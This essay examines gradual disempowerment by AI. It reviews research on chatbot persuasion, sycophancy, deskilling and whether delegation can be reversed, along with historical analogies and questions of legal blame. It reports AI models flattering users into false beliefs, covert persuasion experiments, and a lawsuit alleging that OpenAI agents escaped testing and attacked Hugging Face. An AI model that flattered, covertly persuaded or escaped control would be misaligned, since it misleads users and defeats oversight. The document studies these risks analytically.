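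If that is right, though, a lack of complaints could equally mean that AI has captured people's preferences or that people are content. Sahoo proposes an index that includes the share of widely consumed works made mainly by humans. That share would show who made the works, but not whether the works had changed what people wanted. He would also give randomly chosen citizens binding power over cultural AI, but they could use it well only if they acted before AI had changed their own values.

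The small number of speakers may be a bigger change. Hayek's reply depends on many producers trying to influence people in different directions. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, point out that a few companies' models talk privately with hundreds of millions of people. Unlike a newspaper article, an argument that a chatbot makes to one person in private is hidden from that person's neighbours and from competitors who might answer it.

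### Persuasion in the laboratory and in daily use

Chatbots are persuasive in experiments that pay people to talk to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Extra training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the listener and using larger models mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

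AI is also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, however, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly.

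Persuasion can also lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with British adults. In the second, a short conversation with a chatbot made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The methods that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. In the model's terms, this looks more like a rise in A than in B, because people pressed institutions harder for something they already wanted. AI could strengthen democratic control in this way, although whoever paid for the chatbot would choose the causes.

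None of this shows what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) and studied 3,160 American voters who had already used it for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary version, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

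Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of voters. The hidden arguments would have shifted about 1%, too few to distinguish from no effect.

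The hidden arguments rarely came up. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's screen, 40% of the people in that group never saw one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more arguments but changed their minds no more than the rest, and weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up. Users also found the biased chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, which is a small piece of evidence that markets still work as a check.

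Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions. A company could train a model to persuade, and people may trust a chatbot more after ten years than after four weeks. The experiment is strong evidence against a quick, secret takeover of public opinion, but weaker evidence about Kulveit's concern, which doesn't require anyone to give an AI system a political instruction. An experiment on one policy over eight weeks could miss AI systems gradually changing what people enjoy, admire and think normal.

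### What people say, write and approve of

Changes in language are easier to trace than changes in values. Yakura and colleagues searched transcripts of 824,634 podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. About 12 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than they would otherwise have expected. In an experiment with 496 people, a chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants later described new pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

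Then "delve" fell to about 15% below the expected level. Many people recognised it as an AI word by then, so some speakers may have been avoiding it, as reactance theory would predict. OpenAI had also released a new model, which may have contributed to the drop. Words less widely recognised as AI words, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed common, so people may resist an influence only when they notice it.

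The same difficulty appears when people use AI to express political opinions. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a main study in which 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version of each paragraph from the person's rating, notes or full text, and the writers could edit it until it matched their view. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

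Readers who didn't know which version they were seeing thought the AI versions came from people with more extreme and more confident opinions. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning writers about this didn't change how often they edited or chose the AI text. Röttger and colleagues trained a system to distort less, but users accepted its text less often, so a company that went by what customers chose would have kept the version that misrepresented them.

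AI may also make people sound more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. Among those who let AI do much of the writing, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less their own, but were about as satisfied. The sample was small, and the heavy users had chosen to rely on AI, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with.

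Even people who judge each suggestion carefully can lose some control. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examined people writing with an assistant that favoured one side. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Similarly, a voter can weigh every argument a chatbot offers and still miss those it leaves out.

Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 is the best evidence of how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary use. Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million daily conversations would still have 76,000 a day of the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and about 5% of those about society and culture, but less than 1% of those about software. An AI model rated the conversations,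 and its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

False beliefs most often arose because Claude agreed too readily with what users already thought. Most of these users asked for agreement, and few checked what Claude told them. Claude strengthened existing beliefs more than it introduced new ones, so Kulveit's account of culture shaping the consumer only partly fits these cases.

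Sharma and colleagues also looked at user ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations. People gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, and well below-average ratings to those in which they had acted on the AI's words and regretted it. Low ratings therefore reflected harm only when people had noticed it. The increase in moderate and severe cases from late 2024 to late 2025 also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people talk about can't fully explain it.

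Public complaints can still correct a company that has followed user ratings too closely. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that many mocked it online, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more weight in training. Users might not have complained about subtler flattery.

### From changed opinions to lost control

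A shift of one percentage point can decide a close election. Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 by less than a point each. Elections still work as a check after such a shift, because voters can remove the winner next time. To disable that check, AI would have to keep moving voters towards whatever the government was already doing, under one party after another.

That would require several things that none of these studies has shown. The influence would have to reach most voters in ordinary use, but Velez and colleagues report that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. Rival AI systems would also have to push in roughly the same direction, or their effects would partly cancel out. Röttger and colleagues found some support for that, since three companies' models mostly changed how writers came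 across in similar ways. But making writers sound more confident doesn't show that they want less say over the government.

The influence would also have to outlast people's experience of the results. If AI persuades a voter that the benefits system is fair, she may reconsider when it rejects her claim. But if she never needs to appeal, she is less likely to notice that officials no longer read appeals. The evidence so far supports a modest version of the worry, that people's approval is a poor guide to whether AI serves them well, but it doesn't show that institutions have started to shape the political preferences of the people who are supposed to control them.

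Researchers could test this more directly by asking people what they want from government, paying a random half of them to stop using AI for a year, and asking again. Even that might miss a slow cultural change. The people who stopped would still talk to friends who used AI, watch programmes written with its help and vote for politicians who took its advice, so their wants could change too.

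## Whether gradual delegation can be reversed

People who gave up AI for a year might find they wanted more say over their government and still be unable to get it. A slow loss of influence is an existential catastrophe only if nobody can ever undo it, so Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment. People who have handed over many decisions may still have the right to take them back, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

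Suppose the bank that replaced its loan officers wants them back after twenty years. It may have nobody left who remembers how to judge a loan, or it may have closed the offices and training courses that new staff would need. Rivals that kept their AI may lend more cheaply. The company that runs the lending system may also fight to keep the contract.

### Four obstacles to going back

People lost skills to machines long before AI. In the 2000s the US Navy largely stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, because satellites did the job better. About ten years later, worried that an enemy could jam the satellites, it brought the lessons back. That was fairly easy, because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject. Advanced AI adds a difficulty, because it can take over judging the work as well as doing it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that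 people may lose the ability to tell whether AI's work is any good. It also expects AI to take over routine tasks first, which are the ones beginners learn from.

Useful knowledge can be lost when an organisation is dismantled, even if its former members are still alive. This happened without AI in the case of Fogbank, a secret material that American weapons plants made until 1989. When the government needed more of it after 2000, the old plant was gone, most of the experts had left and the records were thin. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method, but the material came out wrong because modern cleaning had removed an impurity that the original workers never knew was essential. Solving the problem took years and tens of millions of dollars.

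Cost competition is a different kind of obstacle, because a company may be able to return to human workers but have no reason to. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that in a simple model, a company that minimises costs never returns to a human worker once AI is cheaper, including the cost of AI's mistakes. The proof assumes that the worker's costs stay the same and that switching is nearly free. Better-trained workers, riskier AI or a new law could change the result.

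The extra cost of going back to human assessors is ordinary too, but it grows if AI keeps improving. If a person costs the bank $300 per loan and AI costs $250, going back raises the cost by a fifth. Once AI costs $10, going back makes each loan thirty times as expensive to assess, even though a person still costs $300.

In politics, people who gain from an arrangement often resist changing it. American tax-software companies lobbied for years against a free government service for filing returns. The government launched one in 2024 and dropped it after two filing seasons. Advanced AI adds something new only if the systems themselves resist, or if the people who profit use AI to persuade or police everyone else.

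So most of what would stop people from reversing delegation is ordinary lock-in. Societies often escape lock-in with help from somewhere that hasn't changed, as the Navy did when it turned to the merchant academy. But AI may spread through nearly every organisation in nearly every country within a few decades, and then there might be nowhere left that could help.

### Evidence that people lose skills

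The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out growths. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

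Sánchez (2026), in a review of AI in diagnosis titled *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a signal that needs testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or the doctors' workload. The doctors were also very experienced, so the result is weak evidence about beginners. And hospitals have a good reason to keep the AI. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

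A Norwegian trial bears more directly on reversal because the researchers later withdrew the AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. They counted how often a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. The less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI use were about the same. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed throughout.

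The Norwegian team suggests a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, so the loss may fade once they stop using AI altogether. This is encouraging, but the Norwegian trial could easily have missed a small lasting loss, because three of its seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

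People can also do worse without AI after using it for a very short time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes randomised trials by Liu and colleagues in which people worked on fractions with an AI assistant, then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%, and they gave up more often. They had probably missed some practice or stopped expecting to struggle, since they can hardly have forgotten years of schooling in one session.

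According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, losing a skill through disuse is in principle the easiest kind of damage to repair, because people can go back to practising. But a doctor who trained with AI from the start would have to learn the skill for the first time, from somebody who still had it.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) is much more pessimistic. In its mathematical model, a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, because people learn in proportion to the skill they still have. In a simpler calculation where practice raises skill by 20% a year, a society that has fallen to half its old skill level recovers in about four years, while one that has fallen to 1% needs about 25.

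The paper says that irreversibility follows from its mathematics and isn't assumed. But the mathematics assumes that people with almost no skill learn almost nothing. In practice, beginners with a good textbook or a foreign teacher learn quickly, and an AI tutor might also teach them. The model's practical advice is more useful than its forecast. In the model, when AI is highly capable, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without it, or one working day a week, preserves 92% more human capability than having no such rule.

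*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) proposes protecting workers' skills by adding a small penalty to AI use. Its model scores skill from 0 to 1 and defines loss as the square of the distance from 1. A person with a skill of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09, while an AI system at 0.8 has a loss of 0.04, so the person delegates more and practises less. A penalty of 0.06 raises the AI's total to 0.10, and the person delegates less. A hospital could impose such a penalty on its own staff's AI use, but a company with aggressive rivals would find this harder.

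Some skills may matter more than others for keeping control. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which two ways of learning leave people equally accurate without AI (68%) but able to catch different shares of the AI's failures. A test of unaided accuracy would not reveal this difference. Delegation might even make people better supervisors if it freed them to study the AI's mistakes.

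### Kings, landowners and oil states

Kulveit gives the example of the British Crown, which kept its formal authority but suffered a lasting loss of power. A reader objected that this had taken a civil war and a revolution, and thought the equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in the rest. That is much closer to the older picture of catastrophe than to gradual disempowerment.

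The Crown made some concessions for reasons other than fear of violence. In 1760 George III gave Parliament the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed yearly payment. The arrangement suited him, but it left the monarchy living on an allowance that Parliament controlled, much as citizens would live on a basic income.

In November 1834 William IV tried to take back power by dismissing a government that had a majority in the House of Commons, which he could still do on paper. His new prime minister, Robert Peel, called an election, failed to win a majority and resigned the following April. William had to take the previous prime minister back, and no British monarch has dismissed a government since. The example supports Kulveit on formal authority. But the monarch's power had passed to other people, most of whom did not want to return it, whereas if AI disempowered everyone, everyone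 would have a reason to want the power back.

The landed aristocrats in Beren Millidge's essay kept real political power for a long time. They protected their rents with the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports from 1815 until Parliament repealed them in 1846. The House of Lords could block almost any law until 1911, when it gave up most of that power because the government threatened to create hundreds of new lords. Duvenaud believes the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. But by the historian W. D. Rubinstein's count, landowners still made up more than half of the richest people in Britain until about 1880, a century after the first large cotton mills.

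One reader of Millidge's essay suggested that aristocrats never mounted a united defence because they acted as individuals, many of whom profited from industry. A landowner could buy railway shares or marry a factory owner's daughter. People can't join the machines in the same way, although this reader hopes they will one day upload their minds to computers. But individual and shared interests can still conflict, since a person can gain from using AI at work while people as a whole lose influence.

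Oil states offer evidence on whether governments answer less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general sign that growing dependence on oil made a country less democratic.

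Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appeared only from about 1980. By then many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and were keeping far more of the revenue. If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm comes from the revenue that rulers control, so a large tax on AI companies could have a similar effect. The long-run evidence is still a reason for doubt. Also, countries that were firmly democratic before they found oil, such as Norway, have stayed democratic.

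Governments that rely on oil also need more people than governments that rely on advanced AI might. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the Shah's exports, which helped drive him from the country in January 1979. A ruler with automated oil fields wouldn't have faced that strike.

### The machine-breakers

From 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their wages. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 troops and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, and the machines stayed in use.

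Farm workers had more success in 1830, when the Swing rioters destroyed threshing machines across southern England because the machines took away their winter work. Courts hanged 19 of the rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), found that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale for years. Labour was so cheap that many farmers lost little by giving up the machines, whereas the mill owners had far more to lose.

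Workers later won by other means. Parliament legalised trade unions in 1824 and gave many working men the vote in 1867 and 1884. Workers could keep trying for decades after the Luddite hangings because employers still needed them. The Luddites' history therefore suggests that a group can recover from an early defeat as long as others still need it.

### Delegations that people have reversed

Australia's Robodebt scheme did a great deal of harm before anyone stopped it. The government tested it in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. Software compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their yearly income in tax records, which it spread evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $13,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months seemed to have earned $500 every fortnight, even while out of work. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could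 prove the figure wrong.

The scheme didn't use advanced AI, and a spreadsheet could have done the calculation. But it removed most of the work officials had previously done to investigate such mismatches. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. Mothers told a royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving the demands.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan didn't fit the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against some of the debts, but the tribunal didn't publish the decisions and the government didn't appeal, so the scheme continued. It ended in November 2019, when the government conceded a case that Deanna Amato had brought with the help of legal aid lawyers. Refunds began in 2020. A new government set up the royal commission in 2022, and in September 2025 ministers agreed to pay victims another A$475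 million.

The reversal depended on people outside the software. Claimants found old payslips, journalists published their stories, staff complained, and a court could rule against the government. Officials could still assess debts by hand. Australia also had no rival that would gain if it stopped, so it faced little competitive pressure to continue.

Some of these conditions might hold even with much more delegation. A cheap AI lawyer could have explained the faulty calculation to every claimant in 2016. But if AI also wrote the rules and heard the appeals, fewer people would be able to notice an error or refuse to go along with it. An accurate and lawful successor to Robodebt would be harder to reverse, because a court would have no grounds to strike it down and the officials who could do the work by hand would still disappear.

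In August 2020, after Covid had cancelled school exams, a formula used by England's exam regulator lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had recommended. Students protested, and four days after the results came out the government reversed the decision and agreed to use the teachers' grades. It could do this because the teachers had already supplied them. If schools had let AI mark everything all year, there would have been no independent grades to use.

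Companies also sometimes reverse their delegation to AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again, after its chief executive admitted that too much focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna could still find workers because many other companies employed people in such jobs.

### Waiting until the problem is visible

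In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson is hopeful because the process would be slow. He argues that an AI takeover or a coup may become obvious only when it is too late, and that somebody will be working hard to make it succeed. Gradual disempowerment, he argues, would give people years to understand what is happening and better AI to help them respond. If everyone were about to lose everything, they would also have a very strong reason to act.

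He suggests a safeguard that could keep working without repeated political decisions. A government would tax AI, give everybody money to invest and let them spend only the returns. Someone with $500,000 invested at 4% would receive $20,000 a year. The income would still depend on courts protecting the investment, but stopping it would require openly attacking property that people already owned.

The answer to Davidson is that people may lose the means to respond while they wait. To respond, they need work they can withhold, enough skill to recognise a bad decision, and officials who will carry out a new one. Duvenaud told Wiblin that forecasting, government and coordination all have to improve before people lose their real power. He added that this work is very hard, but less neglected than it may look because almost nobody opposes better institutions.

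A made-up example shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose that over twenty years the chance that people know the right remedy rises steadily from 20% to 80%, while the chance that they can still impose it falls steadily from 80% to 20%. Acting at the start or the end succeeds 16% of the time, while acting after ten years succeeds 25% of the time. Waiting a while is sensible in this example, but people would have to recognise the halfway point in time. Meanwhile, they could keep their options open by preserving skills and paper records, even without knowing the final remedy.

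Davidson also doubts that culture would change as drastically as the gloomier scenarios require, because large changes often happen as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch with those who make decisions. The co-author expects nearly everyone to lose influence in the same way.

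In November 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about how much decision-making to hand over to AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

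Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek, 2026). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction works well for a single car, but gradual delegation consists almost entirely of tasks like checking benefit claims and approving loans. Once AI does nearly all of this work, it has a large influence over how people live, even if nobody voted to be governed by it.

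Davidson is more willing to hand over government itself. He thinks withholding control from well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Even if he is right, a country would want a way to take control back in case it had misjudged the AI. It could test whether it still could by returning an important task to human officials for a month every few years. If the officials couldn't do it, the country would find out while some of the people who used to do the work were still around to teach them.

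## Whether a structural catastrophe is AI risk or governance failure

Suppose a country runs that test and finds that its officials can no longer do the work. Investigators discover that every AI system did what its owner wanted and that every company and ministry obeyed the law. Each handed its work to AI because its rivals had. Citizens still vote, but the people they elect can't change how the country works. Some investigators blame AI, while others call it a governance failure, meaning that laws, agencies and agreements failed to protect people as they should have.

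### Causes older than AI

Competition, weak law and concentrated ownership existed long before AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, trace the large social risks of AI to people and organisations pursuing their own interests, with AI "merely serving as an amplifier of existing instabilities".

Blaming AI can also protect the people who made the decisions. If a bank's directors dismiss their loan officers and newspapers report that AI took the jobs, readers don't learn who the directors were or that the legislature spent twenty years rejecting a law that would have prevented the dismissals.

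The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2021 that most fears about technology are really fears about "how capitalism will use technology" (quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). He thought people would worry much less about a new technology if the whole world worked like Denmark, with universal health care and perhaps a basic income.

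He is probably right, but blaming capitalism alone is too narrow. The gradual disempowerment argument also covers armies and ministries, and a communist state with a better-armed neighbour would have the same reason to automate its army. The case for governance failure is stronger if it includes the lack of any authority that can make rival states keep agreements.

### What changes when nobody needs the workers

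Denmark's history also supports the investigators who blame AI. In 1899 Danish employers locked out about 40,000 workers for more than three months to try to weaken the unions. The employers settled that September and recognised the workers' right to organise, in an agreement that shaped Danish labour relations for generations. They had nobody else to run their factories, but with machines that could do the work, they could have continued the lockout for as long as they liked.

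If AI removes that dependence on people, a law that did little harm in 2020 could become dangerous even if its wording stays the same. A sceptic may object that companies and governments never served people very well. But if people did fairly well under badly designed institutions, something other than good design must have protected them, and it was plausibly their usefulness to those institutions.

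The investigators could agree on all these facts and still disagree about the cause. People blame a house fire on a dropped match and not on the oxygen in the room, although the fire needed both. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained that we tend to pick out whatever was abnormal. We would blame the oxygen for a fire in a factory process designed to keep oxygen out. Someone who considers weak law normal will blame AI for the catastrophe, while someone who thinks governments owe their citizens better law will blame the government.

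### Removing one cause at a time

A counterfactual test asks what would have happened if one thing had been different. Suppose people lose their influence if AI does their work and the law gives them no other protection. If AI does 90% of essential work and the law leaves 60% of the displaced people unprotected, 54% of people lose their influence. The table shows how that figure changes if AI does less of the work or the law protects more of the people displaced.

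| | Law leaves 20% of displaced people unprotected | Law leaves 60% unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 10% of essential work | 2% lose their influence | 6% lose their influence |
| AI does 90% of essential work | 18% lose their influence | 54% lose their influence |

If the country keeps its weak law but has much less AI, the loss falls from 54% to 6%. If it keeps the AI but improves the law, the loss falls to 18%. Either change would leave most people with their influence, so both AI and weak law caused the outcome.

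The collapse of Newfoundland's cod also had two causes, factory trawlers and weak limits on fishing. For more than four centuries, most of the fishing grounds were open to any country's boats, and the cod survived. Factory trawlers arrived in the 1950s, and by 1968 the yearly catch had passed 800,000 tonnes, far more than earlier fleets had taken. The cod would probably have survived, even under the old rules, if the trawlers had never come, or if governments had strictly limited them. Canada could set such limits after it took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, but it allowed too much fishing. Improving institutions therefore takes more than giving them new powers.

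The investigators might still want to know how much of the blame belongs to AI. People have long asked a similar question about genes and upbringing. CfEY's *Genetic Nurture* (2021) credits the neuroscientist Donald Hebb with the well-known reply that this is like asking whether a rectangle's length or width matters more to its area.

The table shows why the question has no single answer. Suppose a country moves from the top left corner to the bottom right, so that the share of people without influence rises by 52 percentage points. If AI spreads before the law weakens, AI adds 16 points and the weaker law adds 36. If the law weakens first, that adds only 4 points and AI adds 48. AI's share of the blame is therefore 31% or 92%, depending on the order. The average is 62%, but averaging the two is only a convention.

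Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

We can still explain differences between cases. As Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability* points out, if a group of rectangles differ only in length, length explains all the differences in their areas. Similarly, if two countries in 2050 use the same AI but people have lost control in only one of them, governance explains the difference. If one country keeps the same laws from 2020 to 2050 but people have lost control by 2050, AI explains the difference. People who talk about governance failure are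 often comparing countries, while people who talk about AI risk are often comparing the future with the past, so both can be right.

The rectangle analogy is misleading in one respect, because AI can weaken governance, whereas a rectangle's length doesn't affect its width. AI companies can lobby for weaker laws, for example, so a country that deals with only one of these causes may find that the other undoes its work.

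### Who studies the problem and who pays

The choice of name affects which experts work on the problem. Kasirzadeh notes that researchers usually treat existential and social risks from AI separately. She gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. He told CNN that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". The investigators' case doesn't fit this division. A computer scientist who tests the country's AI models will find nothing wrong with them, while a political scientist who studies its laws may not know how quickly AI can take over the remaining work.

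Funders tend to make the same division. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety researchers concentrate on harmful capabilities and don't look enough at what happens after people start using AI. They also point out that the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI harms, relies on news reports. It is therefore likely to miss gradual changes, such as a bank replacing 3% of its loan officers every year for twenty years.

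Remedies for AI risk include model testing, alignment research and limits on development, while remedies for governance failure include competition law, taxes and stronger unions. A country could use all of them, but funders may prefer some to others. An AI company, for example, has good reason to fund research that makes its models safer, but much less reason to fund a campaign to raise its taxes.

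### Where the EU and MIT would put the case

The European Union's AI Act ties "systemic risk" to individual models, so the term fits the investigators' case less well than it seems to. Article 3 defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that at least equal those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A thousand smaller models that took 10^22 calculations each would together reach that figure, but none would come close alone. The European Commission can designate a model for other reasons, including its impact, but it still has to identify a particular model.

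The Act's list of possible harms is broader. *Recital 110*, which helps explain the rules, mentions damage to democratic processes and economic security. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which is voluntary for companies that make general-purpose AI, includes concentration of power among the examples they should draw on when identifying risks.

Companies that sign the code must always consider four risks, one of which is "loss of control", defined as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The investigators' case doesn't fit this definition, because the bank's directors could shut down their model at any time. They keep it running because the bank would otherwise lose its customers to rivals. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" doesn't cover the case either, because it requires an incident or malfunction, and every system in the case worked.

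While the code was still a draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* raised a related concern that the code's risk categories could draw effort away from better-documented harms, or lead companies to handle those harms by examining models out of context. Other parts of the Act do regulate how organisations use AI, for example by treating credit scoring as high-risk and requiring human oversight. But a bank could meet that requirement with a few supervisors and almost no loan officers.

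The MIT AI Risk Repository covers much more. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists, because people were using the same words for different problems. The repository has no minimum level of capability. It sorts risks into 24 types, and, going by the descriptions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the investigators' case fits at least five of them:

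- loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI
- concentration of power
- the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort
- governance failure
- risks from many AI systems interacting

The repository therefore classifies governance failure as one kind of AI risk, so the investigators wouldn't have to choose between the two. But it defines governance failure as regulation that doesn't keep pace with AI, which leaves out older problems such as concentrated ownership. Its competition category fits less well than its name suggests, because it covers races that lead developers to release unsafe and error-prone systems.

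The repository also classifies each risk by whether AI, a human or something else caused it. The directors' decisions suggest a human cause, but "other" might fit a result that nobody chose. However researchers classify the case, the repository creates no duty to prevent it. The EU's rules create duties, but only for a narrower set of risks.

### A harm with a defendant

California's case against OpenAI shows what a court can do when it has somebody to hold responsible. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over July's attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of causing a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that its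 agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it.

In its complaint, the state rejects stories about "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It is making the argument about hidden responsibility in legal form, since a story about machines running wild would make OpenAI look like a bystander. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state proves its case, it will have identified the company responsible, the victim, the date of the attack and safeguards the company could have used, and the court can order OpenAI to change its practices and pay penalties.

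According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but American courts don't always excuse a company because its whole industry has the same problem. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for coal barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

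Courts can sometimes assign responsibility even when nobody knows which company caused an injury. In 1980 California's Supreme Court considered the case of women who said they had developed cancer or other growths because their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy. They couldn't tell which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills. The court allowed them to sue the companies that had sold a substantial share of the drug, and each company would pay in proportion to its share of the market.

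The investigators could calculate each bank's share of the lending market in the same way, but they would have no unlawful act to connect it to, because the banks lent legally and their software worked. If any one bank had kept its loan officers, it would have lost business to its rivals and the outcome for the country would have been much the same. AI and weak law therefore both count as causes under the counterfactual test, but no single bank does. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that uncertainty about causes limits what liability can do.

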